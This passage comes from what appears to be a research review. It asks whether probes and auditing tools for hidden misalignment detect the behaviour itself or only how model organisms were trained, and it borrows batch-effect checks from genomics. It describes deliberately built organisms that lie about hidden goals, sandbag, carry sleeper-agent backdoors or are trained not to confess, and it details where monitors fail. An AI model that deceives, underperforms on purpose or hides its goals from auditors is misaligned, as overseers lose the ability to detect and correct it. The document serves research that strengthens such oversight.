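| Instructed-lying probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the instructed-lying probe's drop came from its threshold. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but a threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them. An AI judge that read the organisms' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

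The prompted and trained lies also differed in subject, so Cooney and colleagues compared them on a single behaviour. They took the instructions behind the organisms that secretly assume the user's gender and gave them to the original model as a system prompt. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these prompted lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its failure on the organisms seems to come from the fine-tuning. The instructed-lying probe had trouble with both the trained and the prompted versions. On the prompted version, its balanced accuracy was no better than guessing and its AUROC was only 0.68.

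Anthropic had worried that training could make a behaviour too easy to detect, but in this comparison training made the lie harder to detect. How a model organism is trained can evidently make its behaviour either easier or harder to detect.

Probe scores can also differ between model organisms with similar behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that deliberately underperformed and another team tried to identify them. Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one such model, Cedar, across many tests. On another, Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when it had received the password that restored its abilities. Cedar's scores were puzzling in tic-tac-toe, where the probes tended to indicate more deception on its correct moves than on its deliberate blunders. The investigators did not trust the probes enough to base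 their verdicts on them.

### Probes trained without organism data

Defenders of probes have a good reply to the charge that detectors only learn how model organisms were made. Unlike a weight classifier, a defection probe is not trained on labelled model organisms. It is trained on two sentences that contain no trigger and no insecure code. It could not have learned from them which features mark a backdoored model, so its success needs another explanation.

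Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for this view. They trained their probes on transcripts that came almost entirely from other models. In each false transcript, the model contradicts something clear from the transcript or from common knowledge. They tested the probes on eight model organisms that deny their hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at mathematics.

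The researchers argue that the probe was right about the last organism, because the model may not "believe" that it has the hidden goal when asked. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it needs independent support, because otherwise any failure of a probe could be blamed on the organism. The researchers looked for that support with a separate tool that interprets activations. The tests also somewhat favoured the probe, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning (which they removed before running the probe). A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the largest probe.

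The test on political censorship uses no model organisms. Instead, it uses models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions because of how their developers trained them. On 90 such questions, every type of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is direct evidence that probes can detect some falsehoods that did not come from a model organism's training. The evidence covers only clear cases, because the researchers used only answers that an AI judge had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. The false answers may also share official phrases that a probe could recognise, although the follow-up question should reduce that risk.

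The reply shows that a probe need not have learned how an organism was trained, but that training can still affect the probe's score. Anthropic fitted each defection probe to activations from the same sleeper agent it was tested on, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism. The texts were generic, but the organism's training had already changed the model that produced the activations. One version of the sleeper agent writes out its reasoning, including that it is now deployed and will pursue its secret goal. That training could link the year, the bad code and the idea of danger so strongly that a probe built from a question about danger can detect the trigger. A model that had drifted into bad behaviour without rehearsing such reasoning might lack that link, and a probe built from the same two sentences could then fail to detect the behaviour.

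## Traces of fine-tuning and the choice of recipe

Researchers can find out how much the recipe matters by installing the same behaviour in several ways and applying the same tools to each model. Several teams did this in 2026, building on a 2025 finding that fine-tuning on a single subject leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

### The training topic in unrelated text

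*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to read this mark. The method requires the fine-tuned model and the model it came from, but not the training data.

1. **Collect.** Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the activations in the middle layer at each passage's first five tokens.
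2. **Subtract and average.** For each of the five positions, compute d = average of (fine-tuned activation − base activation). Averaging over so many passages mostly removes whatever is specific to one of them and leaves what fine-tuning adds to all of them.
3. **Decode.** Turn d into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens does this by applying the model's last step, which converts activations into token probabilities, directly to d. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of d into a prompt that repeats one word after another, and records which token the model repeats next.
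4. **Steer.** Add a multiple of d to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and see what it writes about.

One model was trained on risky financial advice. Its decoded tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. Across kinds of model organism, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training.

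Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The researchers then gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to an auditing agent, a language model that had to work out what each organism had trained on. Other agents could only chat with the organism and its base model. A grader scored the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or more meant specific details.

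| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms graded 2 or more | Organisms graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace also appears in the model's outputs. *Diff Mining* compares only the two models' output probabilities on unrelated text, and still recovers tokens that reveal what the fine-tuning was about.

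An agent that answers "cake baking" has identified the subject of the training documents but has not discovered that the model now gives false baking advice. Fine-tuning leaves traces in harmless models too. Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly readable traces in image-and-text models that other researchers had adapted to a specialist field. However, one organism had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences, and its decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The trace must have come from the preference, since the training text never mentioned cats.

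### Overfitting to one subject

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples a little better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they ran the fine-tuned model with one component of its activations replaced:

new activation = P × (base activation) + (I − P) × (fine-tuned activation)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d, and I − P keeps the rest. The change made all three tested models worse at predicting their training documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. It made the third, a Gemma model, worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions did about as much harm, so the result for that model is unclear.

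Training a raw model to chat, which uses examples on many subjects, left little or no trace. The trace of narrow fine-tuning was strong enough to remain detectable even after chat training was added to the comparison. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw pretrained models, so that the difference also included all of the chat training, their agent did about as well as before.

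A tool that relies on the trace could therefore succeed on model organisms but find nothing in a model that went wrong during broad training. However, Cloud and Slocum point out in *Narrow finetuning is different* that narrow fine-tuning also happens outside research. For example, OpenAI's customers can fine-tune its models on their own data, and the trace could be useful there.

### One behaviour from seven recipes

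The organisms in that study differed in both behaviour and training. Szablewski and colleagues separated the two by training 61 organisms with three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. The base models were OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six were ordinary fine-tuning on transcripts, on synthetic documents or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they called integrated DPO, repeated OLMo's own DPO stage with the behaviour written into less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs. This was possible because OLMo's developers had published the pairs. An organism made this way never goes through a separate round of fine-tuning, which is probably closer to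 how an accidental behaviour would arise.

The team adjusted the training settings to match behaviour rates, and nearly all organisms came within six percentage points of the integrated version. On OLMo, the rates were about 23–31% for the cake facts (3% in the original model), 9–15% for Italian food (3%) and 75–81% for submarines (21%). The team also gave samples of each organism's ordinary answers to a language model that had not been told the behaviour. It seldom identified the behaviour, except in the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the team left all document-trained submarine organisms out of the main results.

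Here are the logit-lens results for the remaining OLMo submarine organisms. The last two columns give the average probability that the lens assigned to tokens relevant to the behaviour.

| Training method | Behaviour rate | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
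| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

In the last layer, the behaviour was about 20 times as readable in one organism as in another, even though the second organism showed it slightly more often. One layer earlier, the organism that was easiest to read in the last layer was the hardest, although figures that small may be mostly noise. A researcher who tested only one organism at one layer could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the logit lens depending on which organism and layer they chose.

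The team also used steering, the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that accounts for the effect of later layers) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. The ranking of the training methods differed between tools, and often changed with the behaviour or the base model. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for steering and activation oracles.

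Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the differences in scores between methods. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake organisms with the examples in two other orders, and the scores changed much less than between methods. But the cake facts were hard to read, so this test might have missed some of the variation.

A better objection is that two organisms with the same behaviour rate could still behave differently. Both might mention submarines equally often, one in passing and the other at length. In a summary of the project's first version, Szablewski and colleagues suspect that their training methods produce behaviour that differs in ways the rate doesn't capture. Some of the spread between recipes may therefore reflect unmeasured differences in behaviour.

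### Students of other organisms

They then used distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on answers written by another (the teacher). They made 96 students, some taught by trained organisms and some by ordinary models with the behaviour written into their instructions. Each student started from a clean copy of the base model its teacher did not use, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up the teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. The researchers again matched behaviour rates, this time between student and teacher.

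Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time for the trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time for their students. The result depended on how the teacher had learned the behaviour, even though the student never saw the teacher's training data:

| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| DPO | 5.6% |

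Students train on transcripts with the same SFT loss as the transcript-trained organisms, so the loss can't explain why the students are harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text, much of which a language model had rewritten or invented, has an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model. A student learns the behaviour only from answers in its teacher's normal style, so it does not acquire that trace. If this explanation is right, part of the 41.1% came from the style of the training text.

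Distillation does not always hide a behaviour. The oracles could read students of the instructed models fairly easily. However, the comparison is not clean, because those teachers brought up the behaviour in up to 12.5% of unrelated conversations, and some of their students revealed it in ordinary answers.

### The dispute over unrelated data

If the trace comes from training on a single subject, adding text on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text. Even the smallest addition made the trace much weaker, and once the two amounts were equal, the agents' average grade fell to 2 or below. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without preventing the model from learning what it is supposed to.

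Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts and got inconsistent results. In eight comparisons on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered the activation oracles' accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average if the teacher had trained on transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points if the teacher had trained on documents.

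The two experiments held different things fixed, which may explain much of the conflict. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents constant and let the strength of the behaviour vary. In their Llama model, the smallest addition removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Weaker behaviour may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit of mixing.

Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate constant but let other settings vary, sometimes by a lot. On OLMo, their unmixed DPO organism for Italian food trained on 2,560 examples, while the mixed one trained on 256 at ten times the learning rate. A difference between these two organisms could come from the mixing, the number of examples or the learning rate.

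The later study also used fewer examples for its document-trained organisms, at most 1,440 compared with 40,000 in the earlier study. Minder and colleagues had found that fewer examples also leave a weaker trace, so there may have been less for mixing to remove. Settling the question would require varying the mixture while keeping the behaviour, the learning rate and the number of relevant examples as constant as possible, and using the same tools throughout.

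Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do it, because it can leave its own trace. In all six of their comparisons, it made a model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's. Their chat data contained a lot of formatted text, and 11.1% of the reasoning from models trained on it was in bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Their organisms had almost no activation trace to begin with, so mixing could only make things worse. Their result therefore does not contradict the finding that mixing helps when the trace is strong.

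### Organisms damaged by training

Wang and colleagues were looking at a broader problem, which is that training can damage an organism in ways its behaviour rate doesn't show. They propose comparing every organism with its base model on three criteria:

- **Behaviour.** The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **Ability.** It should still do well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversation.
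- **Naturalness.** A judge that sees reasoning from both models on the same maths problems should not be able to tell which model wrote it, and activation differences on unrelated text should not reveal the training.

They applied these criteria to Pando, a published collection of organisms that follow a hidden rule when they make decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training taught the organisms to reply with a single word, so they could stop explaining their answers, and an auditor who asked for reasons might get none. On average, the organisms kept 86% of the base model's MT-Bench score but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning.

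Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these organisms with DPO, keeping the base model and hidden rules the same. Both scores improved significantly, as did general knowledge. The researchers then tested nine tools for recovering the rules. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the lens improved.

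They found a similar pattern in 19 of the OLMo organisms from Szablewski and colleagues. The behaviour was easier to read with the logit lens in organisms that scored higher for general knowledge (correlation 0.76), conversation (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). These 19 organisms also differed in recipe and behaviour, so the correlations do not show that damage makes an organism hard to read. The retrained Pando organisms are better evidence because each one had a counterpart with the same rule, but their recipe and damage also changed together.

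The pattern did not hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also trained medical organisms with biases about patients' race, sex and age. Among organisms with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those that kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among organisms that over-diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, it revealed less of the bias in those that conversed better (−0.40).

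Unrealistic organisms can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Integrated and distilled organisms are arguably more realistic than ordinary ones, and they are harder to read with activation oracles. Undamaged organisms are also more realistic, but they are often easier to read with the logit lens. A team therefore can't correct for an artificial recipe by marking down every score.

To reduce the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend moving the organism's weights part of the way back towards the base model:

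new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

One organism with an age bias showed it about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rarely to qualify at q = 0.6 or below. As q fell, its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved back towards the base model's. Models at different distances from the base model can thus show the same bias at nearly the same rate, and a detector that measures this distance would score them differently.

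### AuditBench

The experiments with matched behaviour rates used small models and harmless behaviours. *AuditBench* uses a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and 14 behaviours that include flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with 6,000 chat transcripts (half of them ordinary conversations) or with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of the model. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, with SFT on answers that did not reveal the behaviour or with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises examples of confessing. These combinations gave 56 organisms.

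An auditing agent could chat with each organism and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the organism's behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on organisms trained on documents and then with SFT, but in only 22.2% on those trained on transcripts and then with KTO.

How much a tool helped also depended on how the organism was trained. Tools that examine activations raised the agent's average success rate on the first group from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on organisms trained on transcripts with SFT, and after KTO they made the agent slightly worse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found the same divide with a method that keeps only the main direction of each weight change. The method did much better than earlier ones on organisms trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those trained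 on transcripts.

Some tools suited one recipe for fairly clear reasons. The best tool overall had the organism continue plain text without the usual chat format. It reached 86.6% on organisms trained on documents and SFT, and 82.6% on those trained on documents and KTO, but helped much less with those trained on transcripts. Documents are plain text, so the tool prompted these organisms to produce the kind of text they were trained on. A model that learned the same behaviour from conversations would have no such documents to reproduce.

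*AuditBench* isolates the effect of the recipe less well than the smaller study does, because it did not match behaviour rates between training methods. Training against confession also changes behaviour directly. An organism that keeps its secret better should be harder to audit, so a lower score on it may be fair. *AuditBench* says that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, and recommends testing tools on models trained in many ways.

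### The same recipe without the behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues provide the best evidence that the recipe can change a tool's score while the measured behaviour stays nearly fixed. Their results do not show that every detector responds only to the recipe. An activation oracle that leads an investigator to submarines has picked up something connected with the behaviour, because nothing about a learning rate or a loss function relates to submarines. The recipe may affect how clearly a model represents its behaviour without changing which behaviour it represents.

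The comparison also lacked matched controls, such as a harmless model trained to discuss naval history accurately. Without them, we cannot tell whether an oracle that names submarines is responding to the model's behaviour or only to the subject of its training.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls for five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but learned to answer them normally. To find the trigger, one method ranked every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to it. For some of the backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found a phrase that appeared in training, whether or not that phrase changed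 the model's behavior.

The controls also ruled out an apparent detection of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The supposed evidence was a set of words used in refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues name only these two results as ruled out by the controls. Their strongest method, which decodes the difference in weights, ranked a token naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

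## Finding out whether a detector reads the recipe

Geneticists routinely check for batch effects, and most of their checks also work on collections of models. Some need only the data and records a team already has, while others require new models.

### Principal components and processing dates

Analysts usually start without a classifier. They compute the principal components of all the measurements and check how closely the largest ones follow the processing date and the outcome under study. A 2010 reanalysis of nine public datasets used R², the share of a component's variation that a variable accounts for. In the bipolar disorder data, the date had an R² of 0.55 with the largest component, and the diagnosis only 0.14. In the bladder cancer data, the largest component followed both the date (0.57) and the outcome (0.65), so the check couldn't show which was responsible.

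Each row of data is one model, and the columns are the detector's inputs, such as average activations on a fixed set of harmless prompts. A researcher compares the components with the label and with every recorded part of the recipe. A large component that matches nothing in the records suggests that an unrecorded factor affects the data.

Finding no sign of the recipe in the leading principal components is weaker evidence than finding one. The leading components capture the largest patterns in the data, but a detector trained on labels can use a small pattern. If the recipe slightly shifts a few dozen features out of thousands, the shift may not appear in any of them, yet a logistic regression could still find it.

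### Splitting the variance

Principal variance component analysis turns the same check into percentages. *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, which applied it to 15 laboratory factors, describes four steps:

1. Compute the principal components and keep the first few, which contain most of the variation.
2. For each component, fit a statistical model that includes all the factors of interest at once.
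3. Estimate how much of each component's variation comes from each factor, and average over the components, giving larger ones more weight.
4. Divide by the total so that the shares add up to 100%.

In one dataset, Chen and colleagues attributed 30.4% of the variation to batch and 1.4% to biology. Another 22.1% came from an interaction between the two, so the batch shifted readings by different amounts in different biological groups. The same analysis of models would use factors such as the label, the base model, the training method and the data source. An interaction between label and training method would mean that misalignment looks different depending on how a team installed it.

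The shares become unreliable when factors vary together. *Batch correction methods for nontarget chemical analysis data*, a study of municipal wastewater, shows this with samples that a laboratory had analysed in a single batch. The researchers labelled each sample with the batch number it had received in a separate, multi-batch analysis. These labels should have accounted for none of the variation, but the method attributed 15% of it to them, slightly more than to the sampling date. Samples from the same month always had the same batch number, so the method could not separate the effect of batch from that of date. If most organisms have adapters and most honest models don't, the split between "misaligned" and "adapter" will be similarly arbitrary.

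### Cross-validation in a confounded dataset

Cross-validation normally splits a dataset at random, so label and recipe are correlated in much the same way in every part. A detector that reads the recipe therefore does well on all of them.

The simulation by Soneson and colleagues shows how far cross-validation can underestimate a classifier's error when batch and group are confounded. It covered four levels of confounding and four kinds of classifier, with ten datasets per setting. When the groups did not differ, the error on new samples without a batch effect was always close to 50%, but the cross-validated error fell as the confounding increased and reached 0% when batch and group coincided.

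They then added genes that really differed between the groups. Cross-validation gave a fair estimate with no confounding or an intermediate amount, but the estimate was again too optimistic with more. The classifiers also used more batch-related genes as confounding increased, especially when the researchers selected genes one at a time. Huster and colleagues selected weights for their backdoor classifier in much the same way.

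*Empirical evaluation of data normalization methods for molecular classification* (Huang et al., 2018) used real measurements. The researchers had measured 192 tumours twice, half endometrial and half ovarian. The first time, one technician handled everything and assigned chips to tumours at random. The second time, two technicians worked in several batches, in the order in which the tumours had been collected. The difference between a tumour's two readings gave the handling effect of its second chip, and the researchers could add that effect to the clean readings of any other tumour.

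They used this to create training sets in which 90% of the endometrial tumours had handling effects from one technician and 90% of the ovarian tumours had effects from the other. One type of classifier trained on these sets misclassified 25.0% of clean test samples, compared with 20.3% when trained on clean data. When the researchers enlarged the handling effects, the error rose to 48.4%, almost as bad as guessing. Cross-validation underestimated the error even after standard normalisation, though it had not on the uniformly handled data.

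### Testing on an unseen batch

The obvious remedy is to test on a batch that played no part in training. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends this over merging batches and splitting them at random. In 2012 two biostatisticians examined how much difference it makes. They trained classifiers to predict whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, using two public datasets that they divided into batches by processing date. They kept the mix of outcomes the same in every batch and repeated each test 100 times. These are the median accuracies with one common way of normalising the data:

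| Dataset | Classifier | Same batch | Different batch | Mixed batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Lasso | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Larger | Top-scoring pairs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Larger | PAM | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Smaller | Lasso | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Smaller | Top-scoring pairs | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Smaller | PAM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Changing the batch lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points. In the smaller dataset, each test set had only 17 tumours, so six points amounts to one tumour. Batch effects did little harm when they were unrelated to the outcome.

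The biostatisticians then deliberately confounded batch with receptor status. They trained on receptor-negative tumours from one batch and receptor-positive tumours from the other, and tested on all four combinations. Accuracy was much lower on the two combinations missing from the training data. The same pattern in a misalignment detector would reveal that it reads the recipe, so researchers should report its accuracy separately for each combination of label and recipe.

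Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested the effect of unseen batches on a larger scale. They trained neural networks to predict clinical and genetic features from microscope slides of tumours, which many hospitals had contributed to a public archive. They compared ordinary cross-validation with a version in which no hospital's slides appeared in both training and test data. With hospitals separated this way, the AUROC fell by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features that they could predict under ordinary cross-validation.

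New samples can reveal an even larger drop. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports that a hospital effect in its blood test couldn't be corrected without making the test less accurate. On new samples later collected from 37 patients and 36 healthy women using the same protocol, its two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54.

A drop in performance does not prove that a classifier was relying on the batch, because hospitals treat different patients, and a real sign of disease may be common in one and rare in another.

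### Predicting the recipe from models that behave alike

Howard and colleagues also trained networks to predict which hospital a slide came from. The average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer, and it stayed above 0.85 after they standardised the slides' colours. Real differences between the hospitals' patients could have explained some of this performance, so they trained another network on patients' clinical characteristics alone. Its AUROC averaged only 0.623. The first networks probably identified each hospital mostly from the way it prepared and scanned its slides.

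The 61 organisms that Szablewski and colleagues released suit a similar test, because they were trained with seven different methods but have closely matched behaviour rates. A researcher would train a classifier to predict the training method from the features that a detector reads, using two of the three behaviours, and then test it on the third so that it can't succeed by recognising a particular set of training examples. Guessing would be right about one time in seven. A second classifier, given only measurements of the organisms' behaviour, would serve the same purpose as the clinical characteristics.

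The classifier would probably succeed. Wang and colleagues found that organisms trained with DPO stay closer to the base model than those trained with SFT, so any feature that reflects this distance would help the classifier tell the two methods apart. But success would show only that the features contain information about the recipe, which a detector may or may not use.

Applying the test to the detector's final score is more informative. This means computing the score's AUROC between two groups of organisms with the same behaviour but different recipes. A value near 0.5 means the score doesn't distinguish these two recipes. A value of 0.9 means it depends heavily on the recipe, or on some difference in behaviour that the behaviour rate doesn't capture.

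### Predicting the label from the records

The test that takes the least compute is to train a simple classifier to predict each model's label from a list of how it was built, without running the model. The list covers the base model, training method, adapter rank, learning rate, number of examples and source of examples. An AUROC of 1.0 on held-out models means that label and recipe are completely confounded, while 0.5 means that the classifier could not predict the label from the recorded factors.

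The result also gives a baseline for judging the detector. In the earlier example where 80% of organisms and 20% of honest models have adapters, the useless feature has an AUROC of 0.75. Now use the adapter record itself as a detector. It ranks the organism higher in the 64% of pairs where only the organism has an adapter, and ties in the 32% where both models come from the same recipe, so its AUROC is

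0.64 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80

A detector that scores 0.75 has therefore done worse than a single column of the team's own records. Even a detector that beats the baseline may not have found misalignment, since it may be using something about the recipe that nobody wrote down. A high baseline shows only that a detector could be reading the recipe.

### Running the detector on harmless fine-tunes

The next test requires honest models built with the same recipe as the organisms. Suppose the team from the earlier example sets its threshold so that 5% of its ordinary honest models trigger an alarm, and that its feature is two standard deviations higher in any model with an adapter. If the team now trains honest models with adapters, 64% of them will trigger the alarm, the same share as among the organisms.

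The team should compute two AUROCs. The first compares harmless fine-tunes with ordinary honest models to measure how strongly the detector responds to the recipe, and here it is 0.92. The second compares organisms with harmless fine-tunes to measure how well the detector separates them when the recipe is the same, and here it is 0.50. If a detector responds to both misalignment and the recipe, both numbers will be above 0.5, and the team will need a separate threshold for each recipe.

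This test covers only the recipes the team tries. Like any matched control, it also can't separate misalignment from the training content that produced it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a version of this test for single answers. They compared two organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, one of which is lying and the other honest because its goal is different. Since the honest model is also an organism, it is a better control than an untouched base model. At a threshold chosen beforehand, their largest probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. In another test, they compared transcripts from the same model about its real hidden goal and about other goals. AUROCs reached 0.997, which a fixed difference between two models could not have produced.

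In both tests, the lies concern a subject the model was trained on, and the honest denials concern one it was not. A probe that responded to familiar subjects could therefore pass both. Ruling this out would require training a model on the same subject without giving it the goal.

### Training on one recipe and testing on another

When a collection contains several recipes, researchers can train a detector on each one and test it on all the others. In the invented example below, each recipe has 50 test organisms, which the detector must separate from 50 ordinary honest models not made by any of these recipes.

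| Trained on | Chats, adapter | Chats, all weights | Documents | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats, adapter | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Chats, all weights | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Documents | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The diagonal cells, which test each detector on new models from its own recipe, average about 0.98. The other twelve cells, which test detectors on models from other recipes, average 0.57. A paper that pooled all the models and split them at random would probably report a score close to the diagonal average, because a flexible detector can learn a separate rule for each recipe.

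The off-diagonal exceptions help show what the detectors rely on. Detectors carry over between the two chat recipes (0.88 and 0.86), so they probably depend on something about the chats and not on the adapter. Scores between documents and DPO are well below 0.5, so whatever marks an organism trained on documents is apparently weaker in DPO organisms than in ordinary honest models. The remaining cells, from 0.49 to 0.61, are hard to distinguish from chance because the standard error is about 0.06 with 50 models in each group. With ten in each group, it would be about 0.13, and much of the table would be hard to distinguish from chance.

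When detectors score high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, each may have learned its recipe, or it may have learned a real sign of misalignment that takes a different form in each recipe. Round 13 of TrojAI has the same ambiguity. Replacing the ordinary honest models with harmless models from the same recipe as the organisms would help distinguish the two explanations. If the diagonal scores fell to 0.5, the detectors had been relying on the recipe, whereas if they stayed near 0.98, the detectors had found something connected with the behaviour or the training content.

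A low score doesn't mean that the activations lack the relevant information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a deception probe on three new datasets and compared it with probes trained on those datasets:

| Test set | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, denial | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
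| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The researchers concluded that all three contained the information, but that the original probe had learned a direction that did not carry over. This is reasonable, with the usual caveat about probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

A leave-one-recipe-out test trains the detector on every recipe except one and tests it on the one left out. *Cross-cohort gut microbiome associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma* did the equivalent with groups of patients, in addition to training on single groups. A good result is stronger evidence than a good diagonal, because the detector's rule has worked on a recipe that was not in its training data. But the recipe must be new in the respects that matter. In the invented example, if the team left out only the adapter chats, the other chats would still be in training, and the detector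 might score about 0.87 by recognising the chat style. The team should leave out both chat recipes together.

High scores on every recipe can also mislead if the recipes share a confound. *Rift* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on one family of models can detect deception in another. This transfer became more fragile when the researchers matched the lengths of the prompts, which suggests that length had been helping the probe in every family. But a probe trained on English lies still had an AUROC of 1.0 in four other languages after the same matching.

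### Control tasks

A very flexible probe can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy may be weak evidence about the model it examines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using control tasks to measure this problem. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could get these tags right only by memorising which word had which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

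| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could memorise far more. Making the network much smaller helped, but dropout, a popular method for preventing overfitting, did not help reliably. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

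For misalignment detectors, the team can assign random labels to recipes instead of words. Every model built with a recipe gets that recipe's label, and the team trains the detector on these labels as usual. Eight recipes can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the team can average over many divisions. If the detector predicts the random labels of held-out models as well as it predicts "misaligned", it can evidently learn recipes just as easily. For a probe that judges single answers, the team could assign the random labels to scenarios or prompt templates.

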